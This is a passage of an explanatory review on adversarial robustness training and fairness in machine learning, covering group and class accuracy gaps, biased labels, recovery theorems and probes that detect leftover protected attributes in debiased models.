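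Robustness training can still change a gap between groups by accident. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) analyze a linear case where the most robust model ignores any feature whose difference between the two labels is small enough for an attacker to erase. When the model drops such a feature, the gap between men and women shrinks if they differ mainly on that feature, but remains if they differ mainly on one the model keeps.

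In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured how robustness training affects the gap between men and women in predictions on the Adult census data. Their models did not receive sex as an input. With ordinary training, a logistic regression predicted high incomes for men 18.95 percentage points more often than for women. Robustness training reduced this gap only to 18.48 points, and reduced a small neural network's gap from 18.64 to 18.30. They then attacked the models by altering six numerical fields, including age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack widened the ordinary regression's gap by 4.91 points and the robust one's by 0.70. Robustness training therefore stopped an attacker from making the disparity much worse, but left the original disparity almost unchanged.

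To reduce the original gap, Rivas and Frank had to add a separate penalty, which applies when men's and women's average scores differ by more than a set limit. With a middling limit, the regression's gap on unaltered data fell to 9.13 points, mostly because the model predicted high incomes for fewer men. The strictest limit cut the gap under attack to 0.25 points, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, fell from 71.9% to 59.0%. Before the penalty, the model had recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 16 points, but under the strictest limit it recognised the women more often, by 20. Rivas and Frank prove that two groups can have equal selection rates with any difference in how often the model recognises their high earners, because a selection rate counts both correct and incorrect positive predictions.

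Other results on group gaps are mixed. Rivas and Frank cite earlier work by Sooksatra and Rivas in which robustness training worsened a measure based on equalised odds, also on the Adult data. *Fast & Fair* (2024) found that robust training could narrow gaps when the allowed changes were large enough. In one experiment, every measured gap in the training data was smaller at a limit of 0.18, but test accuracy fell from about 78% to 73%. At a limit of 0.2, the model eventually stopped making positive predictions, so all groups had the same selection rate of zero.

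### Accuracy gaps between classes

A larger literature uses "fairness" differently, to mean equal accuracy across the classes a model predicts, such as cats and cars. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each class. With ordinary training, accuracy was 98% on cars and 89% on cats. After robustness training, it fell to 93% and 65%, so the gap grew from under 10 points to 28. Under attack, accuracy was 67% on cars and 17% on cats.

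Their explanation uses two equally common classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. A robust linear model has to separate the classes as though an attacker had pulled both towards the middle. This shifts the boundary towards the harder class, which raises that class's error and lowers the other's. As a remedy, they measure each class's errors on held-out data during training and give more weight or larger training perturbations to any class that does much worse than average. Reweighting reduced the worst class's error on unaltered pictures from about a third to 22.5%, with little change in the average.

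Hu and colleagues studied a different cause, class imbalance. In their main model, both classes are equally spread out, and robustness reduces accuracy equally for both if they are equally common. The accuracy gap between the classes widens when one is rarer. In one example, the common class is about seven times as frequent as the rare one, and the data contain four strong features and 48 weak ones. An ordinary model misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand members of either class. The robust model does as well on the common class but gets half of the rare class wrong, because it discards the weak features and favours the common class in unclear cases. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, since a class can be both hard to classify and rare.

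The pattern has persisted in newer models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 robust image models and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger differences between classes. Cats were the most vulnerable class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, even though the models were trained in different ways, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the pictures. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes earlier work in which allowing larger changes to the images during training also increased the variation between classes. Researchers have proposed many remedies since Xu and colleagues' paper. One, from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), trains for the worst-case mix of classes and can make an existing robust model fairer across classes in two more passes through the data.

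None of these results shows that robustness training harms women or an ethnic minority. Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that a robust face-recognition system might protect ethnic groups unequally, but their experiments only compare classes of objects and digits. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) did examine protected groups in *Fairness Through Robustness*, but in image models without robustness training. They estimated how far each photograph was from the point where the model's prediction would change. In every network they tested for guessing age from faces, photographs of Black people tended to be closer to that point than other photographs, and so were easier to attack. Two groups can therefore have equal error rates on unaltered photographs and still differ in how easily someone can cause an error, which demographic parity and equalised odds do not measure.

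Fairness methods can also weaken robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that enforcing fairness can leave data points closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change to the input can flip the prediction. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that methods that give an underrepresented group more influence in training can make that group easier to attack. A developer who needs both fairness and robustness has to train and test for both.

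### Using the robustness objective for fairness

The lending example suggests a way to use robustness training for fairness. The gap remained because the attack could change the first feature by only 0.1, while the groups differed by 0.5. If the attack could change that feature freely, it could raise the loss without limit whenever the feature had any weight, so training would drive the weight to zero and the gap would close.

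Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this idea into a method. They compare it to studies in which researchers send employers the same CV under different names to see whether the response changes. The engineer first chooses "sensitive" directions, which are combinations of features that should not affect the decision. For each person x with label y, the attack then looks for a comparable person x′ on whom the model does badly:

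x* = argmax_{x′} [ L(W, x′, y) − λ d(x′, x)² ]

The distance d ignores movement along the sensitive directions, so the attack can change those features without penalty, but any other change is penalized. The method adjusts the penalty weight λ to keep the average squared distance within a set limit, and trains the model on x*. The aim is individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, but this does not guarantee equal selection rates. If men and women in the lending example also differed on the second feature, a gap in selection rates would remain.

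For the Adult data, Yurochkin and colleagues used the sex and race columns as sensitive directions, along with the direction that best predicted sex from the other features. This last direction resembles a debiasing adversary, but it is linear and they fixed it before training. They then tested whether predictions changed when they switched a person's entry from "husband" to "wife", or altered only sex and race. The last column below gives the gap between men and women in how reliably each model recognised an income class.

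| | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Same prediction whatever the sex and race | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| Sensitive subspace robustness | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |

Zhang and colleagues' version of adversarial debiasing more than halved the gap between men and women. But changing "husband" to "wife" changed the prediction for 19% of people, compared with 15% under ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' toy model may explain why. It gave group membership a negative weight, so changing someone's group changed their score. A model can therefore treat two groups equally on average by treating otherwise identical members of each group differently.

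Sensitive subspace robustness had the smallest gap and the most consistent predictions, but it lost four points of balanced accuracy. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that its score for sex and race was partly built in, because the method trains directly against changes in those columns. The husband-and-wife result is better evidence, since they did not list marital role among the sensitive directions. Someone also has to decide which features should not matter, and that choice determines which people count as comparable.

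### What happens when the adversary changes

A model can defeat the adversary it trained against and still fail against another. Robustness researchers learned this when new attacks broke many defences that had looked strong. Some of these defences had only hidden the gradient that the earlier attacks used. For example, if a model first rounds every feature to the nearest whole number, most tiny changes to the input don't affect its output. Its gradient is therefore almost always zero, and projected gradient descent can't use it to find an attack. Inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences had hidden their gradients without becoming robust, as Shah and colleagues recount.

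The standard response is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The paper also recommends trying many attacks on each image and counting the defence as beaten if any succeeds, which is a harder test than averaging over attacks.

Even an attack described as adaptive can be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence whose designers had tested it with such an attack, and found that the attack did hardly any better than one that ignored the defence. The paper treats this as a warning sign, since knowledge of a defence should nearly always help an attacker. The attack had averaged several altered images, each produced by a method that did not work on the model, and the average was unlikely to work much better.

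The problem also affects language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) deals with instructions that an attacker hides in material Google's Gemini models read. It criticises many academic evaluations for using fixed attacks, because a real attacker who knows the defence will probably adapt to it. Robustness training has held up better than many rival defences, and Shah and colleagues still describe it as the dominant one. Some other methods don't depend on a particular attack, because they prove that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction.

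For debiasing, the counterpart of an adaptive attack is a new probe that an engineer trains on the finished model. This test is, if anything, more necessary for debiasing than for robustness, because a debiasing adversary can fall behind the encoder during training, as Čevora pointed out. A new probe avoids this problem because the encoder no longer changes while the probe trains. Robustness training computes a fresh attack against the current weights at every step, so the attack cannot fall behind the model, although it may not move the input as far as the limit allows. Rivas and Frank, for instance, set a limit of 0.3 in training, but their ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by only 0.1. They used larger steps for the final test.

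## What happens when the recorded labels are biased

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to a firm, and half of each group were qualified. The managers judged every man and every unqualified woman correctly, but they recorded 200 of the 500 qualified women, or 40%, as unsuitable. The recorded base rates are therefore 50% for men and 30% for women, although the true rates are equal. The firm then trains a model on these records.

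A model that copies these records satisfies equalised odds perfectly, yet it rejects 200 qualified women. A model that correctly identified every qualified applicant would fail equalised odds because, among the people the managers recorded as unsuitable, it would accept 200 of the 700 women and none of the 500 men. An equalised-odds adversary receives the recorded label, so it could identify every accepted applicant with a negative label as a woman. Training would then penalise the model for correctly accepting those women.

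Demographic parity ignores the recorded label, so a model can satisfy it by accepting all the qualified applicants, 500 men and 500 women. Much worse models can satisfy it too. Suppose the managers hired no woman who had taken a career break, and rejected the 200 qualified women for that reason. Nobody resembling these women has a positive label, so the records contain no evidence that they are better than the 500 unqualified women. A model that has to accept 200 more women can then only pick at random from the 700 with negative labels. On average, it would pick 57 qualified women and 143 unqualified ones. It could instead reach parity by rejecting 200 qualified men.

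| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted | Mistakes according to the records | Mistakes according to true qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Accepts every qualified applicant | 500 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Copies the records and adds 200 women at random | 500 | 500 | 200 | about 286 |
| Copies the records but drops 200 men | 300 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

The last three models satisfy demographic parity, which makes the numbers of men and women match but does not identify the women the managers wrongly rejected.

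### Why a loss of accuracy can be the correction

The three parity models each disagree with the records 200 times, and no parity model could do better here. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity

error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ |base rate for men − base rate for women|

The bound holds because a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate. For example, if 50% of men have a positive label and a model accepts 40% of them, it must be wrong about at least 10% of men. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate. Its distances from the base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to at least 0.2, so the two error rates do too. The model that accepts every qualified applicant has error rates of 0 for men and 0.2 for women, so it meets the bound exactly.

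Zhao and Gordon present the bound as a trade-off between fairness and usefulness, which is correct if the labels are correct. In the hiring example, the true base rates are equal, so the bound does not rule out a parity model that predicts true qualification perfectly. That model's entire measured loss of accuracy comes from correcting the managers' mistakes. But the firm cannot tell this from the accuracy figure, because the model that adds women at random and the one that drops qualified men also score 90%.

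Zhao and Gordon also trained a network with an adversary on the Adult census data. As they raised the adversary's weight from 0 to 5, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes fell from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while the overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. At a weight of 50, the gap was 2.8 points and the error was 20.1%. The labels in this dataset record income, so the extra errors were real mistakes.

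### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

The career-break case is hard because the managers' mistakes followed a feature. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study an easier case, in which every qualified woman had the same chance of a wrongful rejection. They also allow for features that sometimes mislead. Suppose that half of each sex have promising features, and that the features are wrong about 25% of people. The managers again reject 40% of the qualified women, now at random. The records then look like this:

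| | Men recorded suitable | Men recorded unsuitable | Women recorded suitable | Women recorded unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising features | 375 | 125 | 225 | 275 |
| Unpromising features | 125 | 375 | 75 | 425 |

Ordinary training minimizes disagreements with the recorded labels. If the model can use each applicant's sex, it does this by accepting the promising men and rejecting every woman, even though only 40% of the women's labels are wrong. This produces 550 disagreements, compared with 600 if it accepts the promising applicants of both sexes.

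Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the model to accept the same share of the men and women whom the managers recorded as suitable. A model that rejects all women must then also reject all men, which gives 800 disagreements. Accepting the promising applicants of both sexes meets the constraint, because it accepts 375 of the 500 men and 225 of the 300 women recorded as suitable, or 75% of each. This model has 600 disagreements, the fewest of any model that meets the constraint, and it is also the best possible predictor of true qualification given these features.

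Blum and Stangl prove a general version. Write g for the women's share of the applicants, ν for the share of qualified women whom the managers recorded as unsuitable, and η for the share of people about whom the features mislead. If the records contain wrong labels but no gaps, training under equal opportunity recovers the right model when

(1 − g)(1 − 2η) + g((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

The first term is the benefit of accepting promising men, as measured by the records, and the second is the benefit of accepting promising women, which can be negative. Recovery works as long as the accurate records of the men outweigh the damage to the women's records. In the hiring example, recovery requires η to be below 37.5%, while ordinary training finds the right model only if η is below about 17%. Recovery is easier when the disadvantaged group is smaller. If women were at most a third of the applicants,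 recovery would work for any η below 25%, even if the managers had rejected nearly every qualified woman.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to features that are more misleading for some people than for others, and to any class of models whose most accurate member is fair on the true data and sufficiently robust.

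The choice of constraint matters. Equalised odds rules out the right model here, because that model accepts 25% of the men whom the managers recorded as unsuitable and 39% of the women. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves missing records. When the only fault is wrong labels, parity has the same limit of 37.5%, by the same arithmetic, because the right model accepts 500 men and 500 women. Sharma and Deshpande prove a recovery theorem for parity too.

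These theorems assume that the groups have equal true base rates, that the features are equally informative about both groups, and that the managers' mistakes are random among qualified women. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and a procedure that finds the best model under the constraint, but adversarial training may produce a much worse one.

The records can sometimes show that the assumptions are wrong. If managers rejected 40% of qualified women at random, then no group of women, however strong their features, should have positive labels much more than 60% of the time. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a test. In one of its toy datasets, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Random errors would have spoiled that pattern, so the men's base rate of 71% must be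 correct. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so random errors can have hidden at most a third of the qualified women. The women's true base rate is then at most 41%, and random label errors cannot explain the gap between the sexes. Passing the test does not show that the assumptions are right, because many different histories can fit the same records.

### When records are missing

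Now suppose the managers judged everyone correctly but the firm lost the files of 200 qualified women. The remaining records include 300 qualified women and 500 unqualified ones. The right model accepts 37.5% of the women on file and 50% of the men. If an adversary forces the two shares to match, the model has to accept 100 unqualified women, reject 125 qualified men, or do some of each.

Favier and colleagues prove that this difference between wrong labels and missing records holds generally. Wrong labels leave everybody's features in place, so a model has the same acceptance rates on the biased data as on the fair data. If the fair model satisfies parity, training for parity can lead towards that model. Missing records change who is in the data, so the fair model may show a gap in acceptance rates on the biased data, and training that removes this gap overcorrects.

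They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have involved this problem. The tax administration's model rated people without Dutch nationality as more likely to commit fraud, and its data came largely from public tips. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing, the records would have contained too many foreign offenders and too few Dutch ones.

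Blum and Stangl find that equal opportunity can cope with both missing records and wrong labels, while equalised odds can cope only with missing records. In the example of the lost files, the right model accepts everyone on file with a positive label, men and women alike, so it satisfies equal opportunity. A firm that doesn't know which fault its data has therefore has some reason to prefer an equal-opportunity adversary, provided it believes that the true base rates are equal.

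### An accurate record of an unfair past

The original hiring records, with base rates of 50% for men and 30% for women, could also have arisen because training colleges excluded women. In that case, only 300 of the 1,000 female applicants were qualified and every label is correct, so a model that copies the records makes no mistakes. If a model accepts 200 more women to match the men's rate, those 200 cannot yet do the job, and the errors measured by Zhao and Gordon's bound are real hiring mistakes.

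The recovery theorems do not apply, because the true base rates differ. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for cases such as when two groups commit an offence at similar rates but the police arrest one group much more often. There is no comparable reason to assume equal base rates here. The firm may still decide, as a matter of justice, to hire more women and train them.

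*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) treats this case separately from label bias. In its example, discrimination keeps some people in worse jobs, and their lower incomes really do make them default on loans more often. The engineer describes how incomes would be distributed without that discrimination. If the link between income and repayment would stay the same, the lender can train an ordinary model on the real records. At decision time, the lender averages the model's predictions over the range of incomes the applicant might have had without the discrimination, instead of using the applicant's actual income.

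The result is a prediction about a fairer world. A lender that uses it will give more loans to people whom discrimination has held back, and some of them may default because their actual incomes are still low. Adriaensen and colleagues could check their predictions because they had generated artificial data for both the biased world and the fairer one, but a real lender has no records from the fairer world.

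### Experiments that plant errors in the labels

To test whether a method corrects biased labels, researchers can start with labels they trust, corrupt some of them, train on the corrupted data and test against the original labels. Most such studies leave out adversarial debiasing, but two described here include it.

Favier and colleagues generated artificial data in which the label was independent of the protected attribute, then added increasing amounts of label bias or selectively removed records. They trained several methods, including Zhang and colleagues' version of adversarial debiasing, on the biased data and tested them on the fair data, repeating everything ten times. Adversarial debiasing performed best overall against label bias but poorly against missing records, as their theory predicts. This is direct evidence that the method can undo label bias. However, the experiment met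 the assumptions that make demographic parity the right target, because the true base rates were equal across groups and the label errors depended only on a person's group and true label.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) obtained mixed results with models that outline an object in a picture. In one test using photographs of faces, they shrank the correct outlines for half of the women. They then measured how much the model's outlines overlapped the correct ones.

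| | Average overlap, ordinary training | Average overlap, with adversary | Gap between groups, ordinary training | Gap between groups, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 93.1% | 92.4% | 5.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Cells under a microscope | 91.2% | 91.8% | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 80.3% | 19.6 points | 13.9 points |

The adversary, which used gradient reversal, made the gap larger for faces and smaller for the other two datasets. Parikh and colleagues did better on the faces by giving the network each person's group during training instead of hiding it, so that the network could learn the two styles of outline separately. When making predictions, they set everyone's group to the one with the better outlines. Average overlap rose to 96.8%, and the gap fell to 0.5 points.

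The equivalent in hiring would be to train with sex as an input and then score every applicant as a man. To do this, someone has to know which group has the more reliable labels. The same features must also indicate merit in both groups, or this method will introduce new errors into the scores for women.

A third study helps explain why hiding the protected attribute might work. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in seven datasets, on subjects such as income, crime and medical images. They then measured how much less reliably the model recognised that group's true positives than the other group's. On the Adult data, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points with no labels changed, 21 points with 20% of women's positive labels changed, and 55 with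 all of them changed. On chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes went from 1 point to 9 and then 48. On employment data with race as the protected attribute, the gap changed much less, staying at 5 points when 20% of the labels were changed and rising to 9 when all were.

Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to proxies. The other features revealed sex almost perfectly in the X-rays and very well in the Adult data, but revealed race only weakly in the employment data. When they removed the strongest proxies, planted errors did less damage. The hiring table shows how this can happen. Of the 1,000 applicants with promising features, 600 have positive labels, so a model that cannot distinguish men from women accepts all 1,000. The men's accurate labels outweigh the women's inaccurate ones. But this depends on the same features being promising for both sexes, and in that case, as Blum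 and Stangl point out, the firm could train on the men alone.

Ceccon and colleagues removed features and did not test adversarial debiasing, so their results support the mechanism but don't show that the method works. They also found that adding people from the disadvantaged group to the training data often helped little. When 20% of that group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller average gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the margin of error.

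### Why testing on biased labels misleads

An auditor who has only biased labels can measure a shrinking gap while the gap measured against correct labels grows. Parikh and colleagues shrank a share of women's face outlines. When they raised that share from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the altered outlines fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, but the gap measured against the correct outlines rose from 5.5 points to 17.0.

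This makes it hard to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of AI systems in high-risk areas to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to show sufficient efforts to detect and mitigate them. Ceccon and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't specify how to do this in practice. They propose a "data bias profile", which reports how much smaller one group is than the other, how well the other features predict the protected attribute, and how much better a model ranks people in one group than in the other. The last measure is meant to detect label bias without clean labels. It rose in nearly all their datasets as they planted more label errors.

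In the hiring example, the profile would probably detect random rejections, because they make women's labels harder to predict. It could miss managers who always rejected women with career breaks, because those rejections would be easy to predict. Ceccon and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ.

### Repairing the label

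Other methods act on the label itself, for example by modelling how the errors arose. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, the engineer writes a short program that gives the probability of each kind of labelling error, and a neural network predicts the true label. For the hiring example, the engineer would specify that managers recorded only 60% of qualified women as suitable. Training multiplies the network's estimate for each woman by 0.6 before comparing it with the record. If 60% of women with certain features were recorded as suitable, an ordinary network learns to give them a 60% chance of being suitable, while this one learns to give them 100%. The firm then uses the network without the program.

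On artificial data, the method came close to the accuracy of a network trained on clean labels. It also worked when the true base rates differed, removing only the part of the gap that came from labelling errors, whereas the rival methods forced the whole gap towards zero. Adriaensen and colleagues also tried it on data about 856 students. The true label was whether a student had passed an exam, and the biased labels were guesses by people whom other researchers had primed to underrate male students. The method predicted the true results better than its rivals, but the rivals scored better against the biased guesses. The comparison did not include adversarial debiasing.

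The method requires the error rates as an input. Slightly wrong rates did little harm in the tests, but the network cannot learn the rates from the biased data alone, because different combinations of error rates and true labels fit the same records. The engineer needs either outside knowledge of the rates or a small set of people with both recorded and true labels. A firm could get such a set by having independent assessors re-examine a sample of its old applications.

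Reweighing requires only the assumption that the base rates are equal. In the version that Blum and Stangl describe, each woman with a positive label gets a weight of 2.33. In the table of random errors, the promising women then have 525 positive labels and 275 negative ones after weighting, so the model learns to accept them. Reweighing can fail if the data have both wrong labels and missing records, because their effects on the base rates can cancel out, which leaves the weights at 1 and the wrong labels uncorrected.

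Relabelling changes individual records, so it has to guess which labels are false. In *Fair-OBNC*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024) train a collection of models and find the records whose labels conflict most strongly with the models' predictions. They change a label only if doing so also brings the groups' base rates closer together. They tested this on bank account applications, after marking 20% of the honest applicants aged 50 or over as fraudsters. After the repair, 11.3% of the honest older applicants were still marked as fraudsters. The repair had narrowed the gap partly by also marking 3.8% of the honest younger applicants as fraudsters, although their labels had all been correct. Massaging, an older relabelling method, left about 10% of the honest applicants in each group with a wrong label.

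A developer may also be able to choose a better target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a widely used American algorithm that rated patients' health risks. As Favier and colleagues recount, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so cost was the wrong label even if the figures were accurate.

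Using a measure of illness as the label would address the cause directly. An adversary could make the scores independent of race, but the model would still predict costs. Within each racial group, it would rank patients with expensive care above sicker patients who had received less care.

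## Whether a new probe can recover the removed attribute

To test a debiased encoder with a new probe, an engineer freezes the encoder's weights and runs records through it to get their representations, H. She then trains the probe to predict the protected attribute, Z, from H alone, and measures its accuracy on held-out records.

She compares the probe's score with two numbers. The first is chance, the accuracy of a probe that learns nothing from H. If two thirds of the people are men, a probe that always guesses "man" is right 67% of the time. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women, and is 50% for any constant guess. The second number is the adversary's score at the end of training. If the adversary is at chance and the probe is well above it, the adversary's failure was poor evidence that the attribute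 had been removed.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets because they knew of no suitable public data on credit, insurance or hiring. In one task, the model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative. They labeled each tweet by its emoji, then deleted the emoji. In the other task, the model predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the mentions deleted.

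The protected attributes were race, gender and age (under or over 35). The race labels came from a corpus whose compilers had estimated race from each author's location and word choice. These labels follow dialect closely, so race is unusually easy to predict from the text, as Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 users. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Both answers to each task were equally common in every group, so chance accuracy was 50% and race alone did not help predict the right answer.

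The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs a list of 300 numbers. The predictor and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units, and training used gradient reversal. The probe had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, so its main advantage over the adversary was that the encoder had stopped changing.

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
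|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

In all four cases the adversary's accuracy was within 4 points of 50%. For race in the sentiment task it was 49.0%, and an engineer who looked only at that number would have wrongly concluded that race was gone. Adversarial training eliminated about 60% of the probe's advantage over chance for race in the sentiment task and about 40% in the mention task, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age.

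The probe was even more accurate on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, identifying race correctly 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0%. Elazar and Goldberg also trained probes on 90% of the tweets used in the adversarial training and tested them on the rest, where they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. If the encoder had merely memorised how to remove race from those tweets, the probes should have failed.

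Historical records are rarely balanced, so they repeated the sentiment experiment with one racial group writing most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, because otherwise it could have predicted race from the sentiment in H. The probe reached 73.5% without an adversary, since race now helped the encoder predict sentiment, and 60.6% with one.

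On balanced data, a representation that revealed nothing about the attribute would not guarantee equalised odds, contrary to the argument in an appendix to the paper. A model could accept 80% of men with positive labels and 20% of men with negative labels, but 50% of women with either label. It would accept half of each sex, so its decisions would reveal nothing about sex, but it would be far more accurate for men.

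### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried several remedies. Larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units, cut the probe's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4% at best, but in the sentiment task every larger adversary left race slightly easier to recover. Raising the adversary's weight, λ, to 5 gave the lowest probe accuracy for age, 53.2%, but task accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.0%, and at the same weight the sentiment model did no better than guessing.

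Training against five adversaries at once, each with different random starting weights, worked best for race in the sentiment task (54.8% probe accuracy) and for gender (54.1%). With ten adversaries, the model could not learn its main task. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding layers and combining the methods brought no further improvement. On the unbalanced tweets, larger adversaries raised the probe's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

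The probe recovered the attribute with only 300 hidden units, which suggests that the adversary had trouble keeping up with a changing encoder. If the adversary had been too small, a larger one should have solved the problem.

Some of the remaining leakage came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times, trained ten probes, and picked out the tweets whose race label at least nine probes predicted correctly, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house". The words in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the probes split evenly. A likely reason is that training adjusts the numbers representing a word only when the word appears, so a rare word used mostly by one group gets few corrections. The same could happen in hiring records with the name of a small college whose graduates were nearly all women.

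Rare words explain only part of the leakage. When Elazar and Goldberg paired an ordinary encoder's word vectors with the sentence-reading part of their best debiased encoder, the probe scored 59.3%. It scored 67.8% when they paired the debiased word vectors with the ordinary sentence-reading part, so most of the leakage came from how the encoder combined words.

### Why the adversary's score is only a lower bound

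On the scale that Madras and colleagues use for adversaries, blind guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Write Δ for the highest score that any classifier could achieve, which measures the distance between the two groups' representations. Then

score of the trained adversary ≤ best score in its family ≤ Δ

A family here means all the networks of one design, such as those with a single hidden layer of eight units. Training lowers the score on the left, but only a low Δ would guarantee that no probe can succeed. The encoder can therefore lower the score without reducing Δ, by encoding the attribute in a form that this adversary does not detect.

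Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, but about mutual information, which measures how much H reveals about Z. An adversary's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the true value can be much larger if the adversary comes from a restricted family. Most methods also update the adversary for only one or a few steps at a time, so it may not be the best adversary in that family.

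They tested two adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, on the Adult census data. A new network with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict sex from H. They then applied standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the same kind of network predicted sex easily. This can happen if, for example, an encoder gives every man the value 5.001 and every woman 5.002. A network with ordinary starting weights barely responds to such a small difference, but if there are equal numbers of men and women, scaling turns the values into −1 and 1.

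Adding similar normalising layers to the adversary during training made little difference. Analysts routinely scale their data before training a classifier, so a later user could accidentally expose the attribute. Some of these representations led to larger gaps in selection rates than a model trained without a fairness constraint.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) largely reproduced these attacks and added one on LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues. LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of eight units, and the attacking network had three layers of 200 units. For the other two methods, the attack was the same kind of simple preprocessing that Gupta and colleagues used. The figures for predicting sex are balanced accuracies, so chance is 50%.

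| Method | Accuracy on income | Sex, adversary of the trained kind | Sex, other attack | Upper bound for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | No adversary in training | 59.6% | 61.1% |

At the setting tested, LAFTR did not hide sex even from the kind of adversary it was trained against. MaxEnt-ARL hid sex perfectly from its own kind of adversary, but the other attack still recovered it. A classifier that predicts sex with a balanced accuracy of 85.2% could also be used as a decision rule, and it would select men and women at rates about 70 percentage points apart.

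These failures can occur even when the task and the attribute do not conflict. Balunović and colleagues built an artificial example with two groups of points. One group has clusters centred on (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other on (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. An encoder that reverses both signs for the second group makes the groups' distributions identical, and the first coordinate then gives the label almost perfectly. Across 100 different random starts, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

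### An upper bound from normalizing flows

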